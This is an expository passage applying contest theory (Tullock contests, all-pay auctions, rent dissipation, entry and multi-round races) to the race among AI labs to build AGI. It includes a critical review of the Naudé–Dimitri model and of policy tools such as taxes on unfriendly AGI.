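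The classic model also assumes that a lab can raise as much money as the prize is worth to it. *Simultaneous All-Pay Auctions with Budget Constraints* (2025) drops this assumption. In the example of 100 and 60, suppose investors would give B no more than $30 billion. A could then win for certain by spending just over $30 billion, and its expected payoff would rise from 40 to 70.

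## Total spending and the number of contestants

The labs' total spending, as a share of the prize's value, shows how much of the prize the race uses up. Economists call this share rent dissipation, where a "rent" is a gain, such as a monopoly profit, that people compete to capture. Dissipation is full when expected total spending equals the value of the prize.

When contestants value the prize equally and one of them always wins, their combined payoff is the prize minus what they spend. Deng, Gafni and colleagues (2021), in *From Monopoly to Competition*, therefore write total effort as the prize minus the sum of the contestants' payoffs. If two equal labs compete for a $100 billion prize, together they keep $50 billion in a Tullock contest with r = 1 and, on average, nothing in an all-pay auction.

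### More labs, smaller budgets

Each of n equal labs in a Tullock contest spends r(n − 1)V/n², so all of them together spend r(n − 1)V/n. In an all-pay auction the total averages V however many labs take part. For a prize of $100 billion, the two models compare as follows, in billions of dollars, if all the labs in the auction follow the same strategy:

| Labs | Each lab, Tullock (r = 1) | Total, Tullock (r = 1) | Each lab, all-pay (average) | Total, all-pay (average) |
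|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 25 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| **3** | 22 | 67 | 33 | 100 |
| **5** | 16 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| **10** | 9 | 90 | 10 | 100 |

As more labs enter the Tullock contest, each lab spends less but total spending rises. A lab's best budget is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its chance of winning, and this falls from 0.25 with two labs to 0.09 with ten. If two of three labs merged, total spending would fall from 67 to 50, but each of the two remaining labs would spend more than before. An observer who tracked only one lab's budget would wrongly conclude that the race had intensified.

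The contest's decisiveness, r, affects total spending as much as the number of labs does. At r = 0.5, the Tullock totals are half those in the table, and spending never exceeds $50 billion, however many labs compete. At r = 2, two labs together spend as much as the prize is worth.

The largest single budget may matter more than total spending for the speed of AI progress. In the all-pay auction, the largest budget averages $67 billion with two labs, $60 billion with three and $53 billion with ten, as extra rivals spread the same total more thinly. The number of rivals can also affect safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show, in Gan's summary, that fragmentation shifts a fixed pool of industry resources toward speed.

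A lab's spending doesn't always fall as more labs compete. In the search contest of Ozdenoren and Erkurt, where labs pay for one experiment at a time, total spending also equals the prize for any number of labs, as long as they can keep experimenting indefinitely. If each lab instead has time for at most ten experiments, at $1 billion each, and can submit its best result so far, two labs run an average of 8.0 experiments each and together spend only 16 percent of the prize. The average rises to 8.4 with three labs and 8.7 with five, then falls to 8.5 with ten.

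An extra rival has two opposing effects on how much each lab experiments. It reduces the lab's chance of winning, which makes another experiment less worthwhile. It also makes a mediocre result less likely to win, which gives a lab that still expects a profit more reason to keep experimenting. When labs can run unlimited experiments, they expect no profit, so only the first effect remains.

### Spending more than the prize is worth

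Tullock's analysis suggested that contestants could together spend more than the prize is worth, which economists call overdissipation. The formula implies this for two labs at r = 3. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1999) reject that prediction in *The Incidence of Overdissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests*. Since no lab will follow a plan that loses money on average, expected total spending can't exceed the value of the prize.

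Actual total spending can exceed the value of the prize because the labs' budgets are random in a mixed equilibrium. If the prize is worth $100 billion and two labs each draw a budget uniformly between zero and $100 billion, one might draw $60 billion and the other $70 billion. Their total exceeds $100 billion half of the time, and averages about $133 billion when it does. The winner never loses money because no lab bids more than the prize is worth, so the losers bear the whole loss.

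The probability of overdissipation falls as the number of bidders grows, to 0.48 with three labs and no lower than about 0.44 with more. It doesn't fall further because most labs bid almost nothing when there are many bidders. In the equilibrium with ten labs, each has a 60 percent chance of bidding less than $1 billion, and one or two large bids usually make up most of the total.

If AI companies together spent more on the race than AGI turned out to be worth, that alone wouldn't prove that any of them had miscalculated. It wouldn't show that they had calculated well either, since the race to the first AGI provides a single observation and both explanations fit it. (People in laboratory contests often overspend even on average, which random bidding can't explain.)

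### How many labs enter

The analysis so far takes the number of labs as given. Suppose instead that any lab can join a Tullock contest with r = 1 by paying a fixed cost F, for example to assemble a research team and its first large cluster of chips.

1. With n equal labs, each earns V/n² from the contest itself, which leaves V/n² − F after the cost of entry.
2. Labs keep entering as long as the next one would at least break even.
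3. Entry stops at about the point where V/n² = F, so n is about √(V/F), rounded down.

With a prize of $100 billion, ten labs enter if the fixed cost is $1 billion, five if it is $4 billion and two if it is $25 billion. The number of labs grows with the square root of the prize, so the prize has to quadruple for the number of labs to double.

Entry costs also use up the surplus the labs would otherwise keep. With F = $4 billion, the five labs spend $80 billion on effort and $20 billion on entry, which together equal the prize. A little of the prize can be left over because the number of labs must be a whole number. At F = $5 billion, for example, only four labs enter, and they spend $95 billion on effort and entry combined.

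Making the contest less decisive doesn't save much under free entry. At r = 0.5 and F = $4 billion, the milder competition attracts 13 labs. They spend only $46 billion on effort, but they also pay $52 billion to enter, so their total spending equals 98 percent of the prize.

Entering an all-pay auction is a gamble because two equal labs that both enter would, on average, make nothing from the auction and lose their entry costs, whereas a lab that enters alone would win the prize without having to bid. If the entry cost F is $4 billion and each lab learns whether its rival has entered before it bids, each enters with a probability of 96 percent, because the 4 percent chance of facing no rival is then worth exactly the cost of entry.

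The square-root formula predicts too many AI labs if the only barrier to entry is the cost of a single training run. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) puts the cost of a frontier run at hundreds of millions of dollars. If entry costs $500 million, a $100 billion prize would attract 14 equal labs, and a $1 trillion prize would attract 44. For a $1 trillion prize to attract just five, entry would have to cost between about $28 billion and $40 billion. Being a serious contender may well cost that much, but the field could also be small because the contest is more decisive than r = 1 or because some labs are better at research.

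Fullerton and McAfee (1999), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, analyze firms that differ in their research costs, and their technical appendix of 1996 contains the condition for a firm to take part. Firm m, counting from the most efficient, does any research only if its cost per experiment is below

(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ)/(m − 1),

where the sum includes its own cost. If two labs pay $1 million per experiment, a third competes only if it pays less than $2 million. Against three such labs a fourth must pay less than $1.5 million, and against nine a tenth must pay less than about $1.13 million. The more crowded the field, the smaller the handicap that keeps a lab out, even when entry itself is free.

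### Barring the strongest contestant

When labs are unequal, removing one can raise total spending. *Rigging the Lobbying Process* showed that a politician who wants to collect as much as possible from lobbyists may do best to bar the one who values the favor most, a result known as the exclusion principle.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 to lab A, 60 to B and 55 to C, and the highest bid wins. As in the earlier example with three unequal labs, C stays out. Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, give a formula for expected total spending when the two highest values are v₁ and v₂:

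(v₁ + v₂)v₂/(2v₁).

With A and B competing, this comes to 48. If somebody bars A, then B and C compete and the total rises to 52.7.

A deters competition, because B often stays out when it faces A. The winning lab values the prize at 88 on average, but A keeps 40 of that as profit, which leaves 48 for spending. Without A, the winner's average value falls to about 58, but B keeps only 5 because its advantage over C is small, which leaves about 53 for spending. Barring A raises the total only if B and C are closely matched. If C's value were below 51.6, barring A would reduce the total.

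A regulator who wants less spending would bar A's rivals instead of A. Barring B leaves A facing only C, and total spending falls from 48 to 42.6. Barring both B and C leaves A with no reason to spend anything. A restriction that hit only the leading lab could therefore increase total spending, while one that hit only the runner-up would reduce it.

That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the highest bid always wins. In a Tullock contest with r = 1 and the same three values, all three labs take part and spend a total of 44.6. Barring A cuts the total to 28.7, because A spends the most and its presence doesn't drive the others out.

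Gale and Stegeman object on different grounds. They point out that instead of excluding A, a politician can do better by letting it compete but giving it the prize only if it outbids the others by a set margin. With a margin of just under 40, A adds almost 40 to every bid it would otherwise have made, B bids as before, and the total approaches 88. A politician who can set such a margin never gains by barring the strongest bidder. In the race to AGI, no single seller announces how far ahead a lab has to be, so the objection matters more for research prizes and government contracts than for the race.

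### Two finalists in a research contest

A sponsor who buys research through a contest faces a related choice, because it can decide how many firms to admit. Fullerton and McAfee conclude that two is often best. Suppose that a sponsor wants 100 experiments, each costing $1 million, and that every finalist also has a fixed cost of $5 million. The sponsor sets the prize high enough to get the 100 experiments and charges the finalists an entry fee equal to their expected profit. In millions of dollars, the sums are:

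| Finalists | Prize needed | Entry fees collected | Net cost to the sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 200 | 90 | 110 |
| **3** | 150 | 35 | 115 |
| **5** | 125 | 0 | 125 |

A larger field needs a smaller prize because competition makes firms spend more of it on research. But the fee returns the finalists' profits to the sponsor, so the sponsor ultimately pays for the experiments plus one fixed cost per finalist. A third finalist adds $5 million to that total with no benefit. A single finalist would cost the sponsor even less but would do no research without a rival. If the firms differ in efficiency, extra finalists are also less efficient. Fullerton and McAfee's proof for that case requires that the ratio of the last admitted firm's cost to the average cost of all admitted firms not fall as the field grows.

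Ozdenoren and Erkurt also arrive at two contestants, but by different reasoning. When firms can experiment without limit, a planner does better with a few firms that search for an excellent result than with many that settle for less. But when time is short and a few ideas are vastly better than the rest, more contestants are better because they raise the chance of finding one of those ideas. Their example is Operation Warp Speed, the American program that funded several COVID-19 vaccine candidates at once.

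AI research may have both features: pressure on labs to finish before a rival, and occasional ideas worth far more than the others. This weakens the cost argument for two labs. Both arguments also assume a sponsor who wants the research done, and they leave out any harm from getting the result sooner.

### Races with many rounds

AI labs compete over successive generations of models, and a lab that loses one round can still win the next. In *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) study two contestants who exert effort in a series of battles, where a rule determines the overall winner from the record of wins. They prove that if such a contest can end after a finite number of battles, expected total effort is less than the prize.

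A best-of-three series shows how early results affect later spending. Suppose two labs compete for $100 billion and each round is a Tullock contest with r = 1. The reasoning starts from the last round.

1. If each lab has won once, the third round decides everything. Each spends $25 billion and expects to come out $25 billion ahead from that point.
2. After one round, the leader will get 100 if it wins again and a position worth 25 if it loses, so it has 75 at stake. The other lab has only 25 at stake. The leader spends about 14, the other spends about 5, and the leader wins three times in four.
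3. In the first round, the winner moves to a position worth 67 and the loser to one worth less than 2. Each lab spends about 16.

Total spending averages $64 billion, more than the $50 billion for a single round. It stays well below the value of the prize because the trailing lab pulls back after the first result.

The general theorem puts only a weak limit on dissipation. With r = 1, the upper limit is 1 − (1/4)ᴸ, where L is the smallest number of battles in which someone can win. This is 94 percent for a best-of-three series and above 99.999 percent for a contest that takes at least ten battles.

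A stronger result covers contests in which only the number of wins matters, not their order, such as a best-of-three series or a tug-of-war. In a tug-of-war, a contestant wins by getting a set number of battles ahead. Total effort in all these contests stays below the prize by a fixed proportion, however long they last. An early win keeps counting in full, so a lucky leader can keep adding to its advantage until the other side gives up.

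If victory requires several wins in a row, a single loss wipes out the lead. The trailing side always has something to fight for, and total effort approaches the full value of the prize as the required streak gets longer. Deng, Fu and colleagues prove more generally that total effort comes close to the value of the prize if and only if each contestant is almost certain to be in a very weak position at some point before the end. They cite Nokia and Kodak as companies whose leads disappeared when the technology changed. Their proofs cover two contestants and battles in which luck plays a substantial part, and they conjecture that the result also holds for more than two contestants.

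Leads in AI products fade quickly. Using weekly data from OpenRouter, Zhang and colleagues found that the revenue share of a typical frontier model version halves within 12 weeks of its launch period. They estimate that a version loses 96 percent of its value relative to the market in a year. Assets that a developer carries over into its next model, such as data, methods and infrastructure, lose value more slowly, at roughly 40 to 50 percent a year. Competition between products thus looks more like the contest that requires a winning streak, while developers keep some of what they gained in earlier rounds.

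### Is AI investment dissipation?

Spending figures alone cannot establish what share of the prize AI companies are dissipating, because nobody knows how much the prize is worth. According to Zhang and colleagues, the four largest American cloud providers planned about $325 billion of capital spending for 2025, and forecasts for 2026 exceeded $500 billion. If three equal labs in a Tullock contest with r = 1 had spent $500 billion purely on racing, the prize would have to be worth $750 billion. In an all-pay auction, it would be worth $500 billion. Both calculations assume the share dissipated, so they cannot be used to test it.

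Most of the $500 billion also buys data centers and chips that can serve customers. A better test of whether spending only shifts the labs' odds of winning is to suppose that every lab cut the same item by half. If the labs' relative chances stayed the same and nobody outside the race lost anything, the money was only shifting the odds. Bonuses that tempt researchers from one lab to another come close to this, although the researchers keep the money, so the labs' loss isn't society's. Computing power used to answer customers' questions fails the test because halving it would halve the service customers receive.

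Spending on research both shifts the labs' odds of winning and produces better models sooner. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models the pace of research as proportional to the square root of the computing power it uses. If every lab halved that computing power, the order of the labs might not change, but progress would slow to 71 percent of its former pace. For a regulator worried about catastrophe, the productive part of the spending could be the dangerous part, and a race that wasted more of its money might be safer.

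Gan calculates from one frontier lab's 2026 accounts that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power went to something other than serving paying customers, compared with 55 percent in Gan's baseline scenario. Not all of that 73 percent counts as dissipation, since it includes safety research and the development of models that the lab will later sell.

The boundary also moves. In its 2026 filing, which Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. It also says that demand has historically exceeded capacity. Chips used for racing now could therefore earn back part of their cost later. However, Anthropic warns that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits them poorly.

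The speed at which model versions lose share looks like stronger evidence of waste. Newer versions from rival developers take about four-fifths of the share that a frontier version loses. Zhang and colleagues estimate that only a seventh to a quarter of investment in versions adds to the total value of those in use, and the rest replaces value that has become obsolete. On those figures, a developer has to spend heavily just to keep its share.

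Yet buyers gain from the turnover. The price of using AI models, adjusted for their quality, falls by about 70 percent a year, mostly because better models appear and not because developers cut the prices of old ones. Zhang and colleagues estimate that when a lab releases a better model, rivals lose about 75 cents for every dollar of benefit that buyers receive without paying for it. The lab ignores both effects, and since the benefit is larger than the loss, it has too little reason to invest.

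The Bank for International Settlements reaches the opposite conclusion, estimating spending at 1.5 times the efficient amount. Its model lets firms react to one another, whereas Zhang and colleagues hold rivals' strategies fixed and so leave out the extra spending that one lab's investment provokes in the others. This reaction drives dissipation in a contest. Zhang and colleagues' data also come from buyers who can switch models easily, and their comparison includes only buyers and developers, not the possibility of a catastrophe.

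Neither result supports treating all AI investment as dissipation. Dividing that investment more finely would require developers to report how much of their development spending goes into versions that will soon be obsolete and how much into lasting knowledge. Zhang and colleagues found no developer that reports this.

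## The Naudé–Dimitri model of the AGI race

Economists designed most contest models for lobbying, patents or auctions. Naudé and Dimitri built one for the AGI race in *The race for an artificial general intelligence* (2018), which *AI & Society* published in revised form in 2020. They started from Armstrong and colleagues' finding that a race tends to be more dangerous when more teams take part, and asked how a government could influence the number of teams and how much they invest.

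Naudé and Dimitri call their model an all-pay contest because losing teams don't recover their investment. The model resembles a Tullock contest with r = 1 in which there may be no winner. It isn't an all-pay auction, because the team that invests the most can still lose.

### Investing until the expected profit is zero

With two teams, team i invests xᵢ and wins with probability

aᵢxᵢ / (bᵢ + x₁ + x₂).

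Here aᵢ, a number between 0 and 1, is the highest chance of success that the team's technology and knowledge allow, however much it invests. The number bᵢ measures how difficult the research is for that team. A team with no rival has half its maximum chance of success when it invests bᵢ.

The prize is worth 1, and each unit of investment costs the team cᵢ. Unusually, the model assumes that each team maximizes its chance of winning rather than its profit, with the only condition that it must not expect to lose money.

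1. Investing more always raises the team's chance of winning, so it keeps investing for as long as it can expect to break even.
2. It breaks even if its chance of winning is at least as large as its costs, or ax/(b + X) ≥ cx, where X is the two teams' combined investment. Dividing by x and rearranging gives X ≤ a/c − b.
3. Naudé and Dimitri call a/c − b the team's competition coefficient. It is the highest combined investment at which the team can break even. If the rival has invested less than that, the team makes up the difference. Otherwise it stays out.
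4. The team with the higher coefficient is willing to push the total past the point where the other can break even. In equilibrium, only that team enters, and it invests an amount equal to its coefficient. If neither coefficient is positive, nobody enters.

Suppose team A has a = 0.4, b = 10 and c = 0.01. If the prize is worth $100 billion, each unit of investment costs $1 billion. A's coefficient is 40 − 10 = 30, so it invests $30 billion. Its chance of winning is 0.4 × 30/40 = 0.3, so its expected winnings are also $30 billion and its expected profit is zero.

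Team B is the same except that its maximum chance is 35 percent, so its coefficient is 25. If B invested 20, A would invest 10 to bring the total to 30. B would then cut back to 15 to bring the total to 25, A would increase its investment to 15, and so on until B dropped out and A was investing 30.

The result holds for any number of teams. If several share the highest coefficient, any division of the total investment among them is an equilibrium. Two teams with coefficients of 30 could invest 15 each, 29 and 1, or 30 and 0.

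### What changes if teams want a profit

A team that maximized profit and had no rival would invest √(ab/c) − b, which for A is 20 − 10 = 10, or $10 billion. It would win 20 percent of the time and make an average profit of $10 billion. When A cares only about winning, it invests another $20 billion, which raises its chance of winning by 10 percentage points, worth $10 billion.

Naudé and Dimitri also consider a race in which the stronger team maximizes profit and the weaker one still maximizes its chance of winning. The stronger team then invests less, which leaves room for the weaker one. (The literature review in the 2020 version states this result backwards, but the conclusion has it right.) They don't solve the case in which both teams maximize profit, although their formula makes that straightforward. For A and B, in billions of dollars, the three cases are:

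| | A invests | B invests | A's chance | B's chance | A's expected profit | B's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both maximize their chance** | 30 | 0 | 30% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| **A maximizes profit, B its chance** | 4.4 | 20.6 | 5% | 21% | 0.6 | 0 |
| **Both maximize profit** | 9.1 | 6.7 | 14% | 9% | 5.0 | 2.4 |

The technology and costs are the same in every row. When both teams want a profit, both enter and make one, as they would in an ordinary contest. The model's prediction that a single team enters and breaks even therefore comes from the goal it gives the teams, not from the winner-take-all prize or the difficulty of AGI.

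Some developers may have that goal because they care far more about reaching AGI first than about profit. Naudé and Dimitri mention an almost religious faith in technology as one motive. But a team that wanted to win that badly might also spend the profits from its other businesses and continue past the break-even point. A team whose investors wanted a return would stop well before it.

The assumption also implies that reducing the number of teams, which was the original policy aim, would not slow the leader. A invests 30 whether or not B exists, because only A's own break-even point limits its investment. In an all-pay auction, by contrast, a lab without rivals has no reason to spend anything.

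### Second prizes and public procurement

Naudé and Dimitri then add a second prize for an advanced AI that falls short of AGI. It is worth a fraction α of the main prize, and a team's chance of winning only this prize is dx/(b + X), where d is at least a. The team behaves as though its maximum chance had risen from a to a + αd.

Suppose the second prize is worth $20 billion and d is 0.5. A's coefficient rises from 30 to 40, so it invests $40 billion. It now reaches AGI 32 percent of the time and wins only the second prize another 40 percent of the time. (Their own formula puts the chance of AGI at 40 percent in this example, because it counts the value of the second prize as extra chance of AGI. The chance does rise, but by less than they calculate.)

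This second prize strengthens the incentive to compete, because a team has to invest to have any chance of winning it. A payment that the loser received regardless of effort would weaken that incentive.

A government that wants to reduce the danger of AGI seems to have little reason to offer such a prize. Naudé and Dimitri acknowledge that it makes AGI more likely and public control more urgent. They recommend it anyway because they think it would encourage teams to invest more in a good, friendly AGI and might make the race too expensive for some competitors. In 2018 they listed higher research quality among the model's results, but they dropped that from the 2020 version. Nothing in the equations measures quality, and the model has no competitors to exclude because only one team enters even without the prize.

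A second prize could start a race. If the strongest team had a maximum chance of only 8 percent, with b and c as before, its coefficient would be 8 − 10 = −2 and nobody would compete. With the same second prize, the coefficient would rise to 8, and the team would invest $8 billion and have a 3.6 percent chance of building AGI.

Naudé and Dimitri propose offering the prize through public procurement, in which governments pay for innovations that don't exist yet. A government could, for example, make its purchase conditional on built-in limits to the AI's autonomy or on testing in a virtual world first. In their column for general readers, *‘Artificial general intelligence’, economic development and public policy*, they add that procurement could promote cooperation and transparency and help cover the high sunk costs of research on friendly AI.

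In Naudé and Dimitri's own model, if the government paid half of A's costs, c would fall to 0.005 and A's investment would rise from $30 billion to $70 billion. Transparency also carries a risk. Naudé and Dimitri quote a finding by Armstrong and colleagues that the danger can grow when teams know more about each other's capabilities.

In the most ambitious form of procurement, a coalition of governments would lead the development of AGI, an arrangement Naudé and Dimitri compare to nationalization. Their model includes neither a buyer nor a coalition, so the case for this has to rest on other arguments.

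### The tax on unfriendly AGI, and patents

The proposed tax falls on whoever builds AGI, at a rate of t = 1 − f, where f is the government's rating of how friendly the AGI is. The builder pays nothing if the AGI is fully friendly (f = 1) and the whole prize if it gets the worst rating (f = 0). The competition coefficient becomes (1 − t)a/c − b, so a 50 percent tax cuts A's investment from 30 to 20 − 10 = 10. At 75 percent the coefficient is zero and A stops investing. The cutoff would be the same if A maximized profit, but A would then invest 10 without the tax and about 4 with a 50 percent tax.

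Patents work in the other direction. Naudé and Dimitri worry that an AGI will make inventions of its own, and that patents on them would greatly increase the value of being first. They want governments to amend patent law but leave the modeling to future research. They expect patent protection to attract more teams, whereas in their model a larger prize mostly makes the same single team invest more. For team A, with no rival in the race, the policies compare as follows:

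| Policy | Total investment ($ billion) | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 30 | 30% |
| **Second prize of $20 billion** | 40 | 32% |
| **Government pays half the costs** | 70 | 35% |
| **Patents double the main prize** | 70 | 35% |
| **50 percent tax on AGI** | 10 | 20% |
| **50 percent tax and untaxed second prize** | 20 | 27% |
| **75 percent tax on AGI** | 0 | 0% |

The 50 percent tax cuts investment by two-thirds but the chance of AGI by only a third, because the first few billion dollars add the most to that chance. Adding the second prize reverses half of the cut in investment. The two policies have opposite effects on investment, and Naudé and Dimitri note that the tax is mathematically equivalent to a negative second prize.

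The tax could replace a less safe team with a safer one, which would be more useful than discouraging investment. Suppose A's AGI would have a friendliness of 0.5 and B's would be fully friendly. A's coefficient falls to 10 while B's stays at 25, so B enters the race instead of A. Total investment falls only slightly, from $30 billion to $25 billion. Naudé and Dimitri stress the fall in investment and don't explore this effect, though it seems to be the better argument for linking the tax rate to friendliness.

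The tax can't make teams more careful in this model, because teams choose only how much to invest. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) remarks that Naudé and Dimitri don't discuss safety. This is true of their equations, but their policy proposals are almost entirely about safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, by contrast, let firms choose between speed and safety.

A small extension shows how the tax might affect such a choice. Suppose A could build either its original design, with a friendliness of 0.5 and a maximum chance of 40 percent, or a fully friendly one with a maximum chance of 35 percent. Without the tax, A would win 30 percent of the time with the original design and 25 percent with the friendly one, so it would choose the original. The tax would reduce A's chance of winning with the original design to 20 percent and leave its chance with the friendly one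 unchanged, so A would switch to the friendly design.

The tax works only if the government can judge friendliness reliably and A expects to pay. It falls due after somebody has built AGI, when an unfriendly AGI may already have done its damage. A team confident in its safety work would also expect a low rate, even if its confidence was misplaced.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a broad definition of an AI system would tax harmless activities, while a narrow one would invite avoidance. Firms could also move data centers, intellectual property or reported profits to countries with lower taxes, or use their political influence to weaken the tax. Naudé and Dimitri recognized the problem of tax havens and thought that taxing AI would ultimately require global coordination, but they considered this less urgent in the short term because only a handful of countries did most of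 the advanced research.

### The forecast of few teams

Naudé and Dimitri concluded that, because AGI is so difficult, the number of competing teams is unlikely ever to be very large. They estimated that there were about half a dozen serious contenders at the time. As evidence, they cited American patent applications in machine learning, which Amazon, IBM and Google dominated.

The number has held up better than the evidence for it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, lists 20 organizations that released notable AI models in 2025, led by OpenAI with 19, Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11. Neither Amazon nor IBM is on the list. On Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, Stanford HAI placed six companies in the top tier in March 2026: Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

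A more generous count gives 11 developers, about twice as many. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* covers six of the most notable Chinese developers (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba), and there are five leading American ones. The field is still small, so the forecast was broadly right.

The model itself, however, makes the much more extreme prediction that only one team will enter unless several have exactly the same coefficient. The difficulty of the research has little effect on the number of entrants. If the research became harder for both A and B, so that b rose from 10 to 20, their coefficients would fall to 20 and 15, and A would still be the only entrant, as it would if the research became very easy. A high fixed cost of entry explains a field of several unequal teams more naturally.

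Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip:

| Developer | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | 1.74 million |
| **Google DeepMind** | 1.58 million |
| **Anthropic** | 1.19 million |
| **Meta Superintelligence Labs** | 1.00 million |
| **SpaceXAI (formerly xAI)** | 0.62 million |

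Unequal amounts don't rule out a tie, since tied teams can divide the investment in any way. But five companies with different technology, staff and costs are very unlikely to have identical coefficients. The figures also include computing power that serves customers, so they overstate what each company puts into the race.

Meta fits the model particularly poorly. Its Arena scores have been flat since early 2025, and in March 2026 its best model was 168 points behind the leader. On the usual scale for such ratings, voters would prefer the leader's answer about 72 percent of the time. Under the model, a team that has fallen behind should have a lower coefficient and stop investing, yet Meta was using roughly a million H100-equivalents. Adding a second prize to the model doesn't explain this, because only one team still stays in the race. Ordinary profit-seeking would explain it, since a weaker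 team can then enter and make money.

The coefficients are also fixed, so no team can improve its position by staying in the race. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Dario Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivaled Anthropic's and OpenAI's best on key benchmarks. If Moonshot had behaved like the weaker team in the Naudé–Dimitri model, it would have quit long before then.

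## Unequal contestants and the effect of a large lead

In most contest models, a weaker lab stays in the race but spends less than it would against an equal, whereas in Naudé and Dimitri's model it quits. The stronger lab can often win with less effort too. Economists call this fall in effort the discouragement effect. It suggests a race with a clear leader might be slower than a close one, and the leader could use its lead to be careful. Whether the race is also safer depends on what the lab behind does to catch up.

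### Values of 100 and 60

Suppose winning a Tullock contest with r = 1 is worth $100 billion to lab A and $60 billion to lab B. Lab A spends a and lab B spends b.

1. One more dollar from A raises its chance of winning by b/(a + b)². At A's best budget that gain is worth exactly a dollar, so 100b/(a + b)² = 1.
2. The same reasoning for B gives 60a/(a + b)² = 1.
3. Together these imply that a/b = 100/60, so A wins 62.5 percent of the time.
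4. Substituting back gives combined spending of (100 × 60)/(100 + 60) = 37.5. A spends 23.4 and B spends 14.1.

If both labs valued the prize at 80, each would spend 20, for a total of 40. The same inequality in valuations has a much larger effect in an all-pay auction, where it lowers average total spending from 80 to 48.

A spends slightly more here than in the even contest, because it has more to gain. If the labs instead differ in ability, both spend less. Suppose both value the prize at 80, but each of A's dollars buys as much progress as four of B's. A then wins 80 percent of the time, and each lab spends 12.8 instead of 20. An extra dollar from either lab rarely changes the result, because B is usually well behind and A would usually have won anyway.

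Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, argue that economists rely on this effect too readily. When labs differ in how much they value the prize, the result depends on which equal contest one chooses for comparison (amounts in billions of dollars):

| Values of A and B | A spends, Tullock | B spends, Tullock | Total, Tullock | Average total, all-pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
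| **60 and 60** | 15 | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| **75 and 75** | 18.75 | 18.75 | 37.5 | 75 |
| **80 and 80** | 20 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| **100 and 60** | 23.4 | 14.1 | 37.5 | 48 |
| **100 and 100** | 25 | 25 | 50 | 100 |

In the Tullock contest, total spending is half the harmonic mean of the two labs' values, so two labs with values of 75 spend as much in total as labs with values of 100 and 60. Raising A's value from 60 to 100 makes the contest less equal and increases the total. The table also fits a result that Nti (1999) proved in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, that a higher value for the favorite makes the underdog spend less, while a higher value for the underdog makes both spend more.

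The effect is clearer in the all-pay column, where labs with values of 100 and 60 spend less in total than two labs with values of 60. There, the stronger lab's extra interest in winning lowers total spending by itself. How much a gap between AI labs slows them down therefore depends heavily on how decisive a small advantage is.

### Head starts and handicaps

A lab's lead in AI is often an asset it already has, such as a better model or more chips. Contest theorists treat this as a head start, which adds a fixed amount to a contestant's effort. A handicap or bonus instead multiplies effort, so each dollar counts for less or more.

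Drugov and Ryvkin's formulas show that a small head start reduces its owner's spending one for one but doesn't change the odds. Suppose labs A and B compete for $100 billion in a Tullock contest, and A has a head start equivalent to $10 billion of spending. A spends $15 billion, B still spends $25 billion, and each is equally likely to win. Larger head starts discourage B. With a head start of $64 billion, A spends nothing, while B spends $16 billion and wins a fifth of the time. If the head start is $100 billion, B spends nothing either.

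In an all-pay auction for the same prize, giving A a head start of $40 billion cuts average total spending from $100 billion to $60 billion. A's average budget falls from $50 billion to $18 billion, while B's falls only to $42 billion. A still wins 58 percent of the time. In both models, a lead reduces the leader's spending before it does much to discourage the laggard, which might leave room for safety work.

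Organizers of competitions usually use these tools to make a contest closer. *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests* (Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee, 2023) gives as examples handicaps in golf and extra weights for the favorite in horse racing. In the Tullock contest with values of 100 and 60, counting each of A's dollars as 60 cents makes the odds even and raises total spending from 37.5 to 40. Counting each of A's dollars double instead lowers total spending to 28.4. A regulator who wanted less spending would therefore favor the leader, although this would also make the leader more likely to win.

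### Falling behind over several rounds

The effect builds up when labs compete repeatedly. In a best-of-five series for $100 billion, where each round is a Tullock contest with r = 1, the labs spend as follows in each position (in billions of dollars):

| Rounds won so far | Leader spends on the next round | Other lab spends | Leader's chance of winning the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0–0** | 17.5 | 17.5 | 50% |
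| **1–0** | 11.9 | 2.7 | 81% |
| **1–1** | 16.4 | 16.4 | 50% |
| **2–0** | 1.4 | 0.07 | 95% |
| **2–1** | 14.1 | 4.7 | 75% |
| **2–2** | 25 | 25 | 50% |

Losing the first two rounds cuts a lab's spending from $17.5 billion to about $70 million. The lab is no less capable than before, but even if it won the third round, it would probably still lose the race.

*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) found the same pattern in a model of research with uncertain progress. The leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) reached similar conclusions for a two-stage patent race. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) tested a version of such a race in the laboratory and found that players made the most effort on average when they were tied.

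The all-pay version is harsher on the lab that falls behind. Konrad (2010), in *Dynamic Contests*, works backward from the last round. In a best-of-three series, if each lab has won once, their combined spending in the deciding round equals the value of the prize on average, so neither expects to profit from reaching it. A lab that has lost the first round therefore gains nothing by winning the second, so it spends nothing and the leader wins without spending anything. This means the first round decides the series, and each lab spends an average of $50 billion on it.

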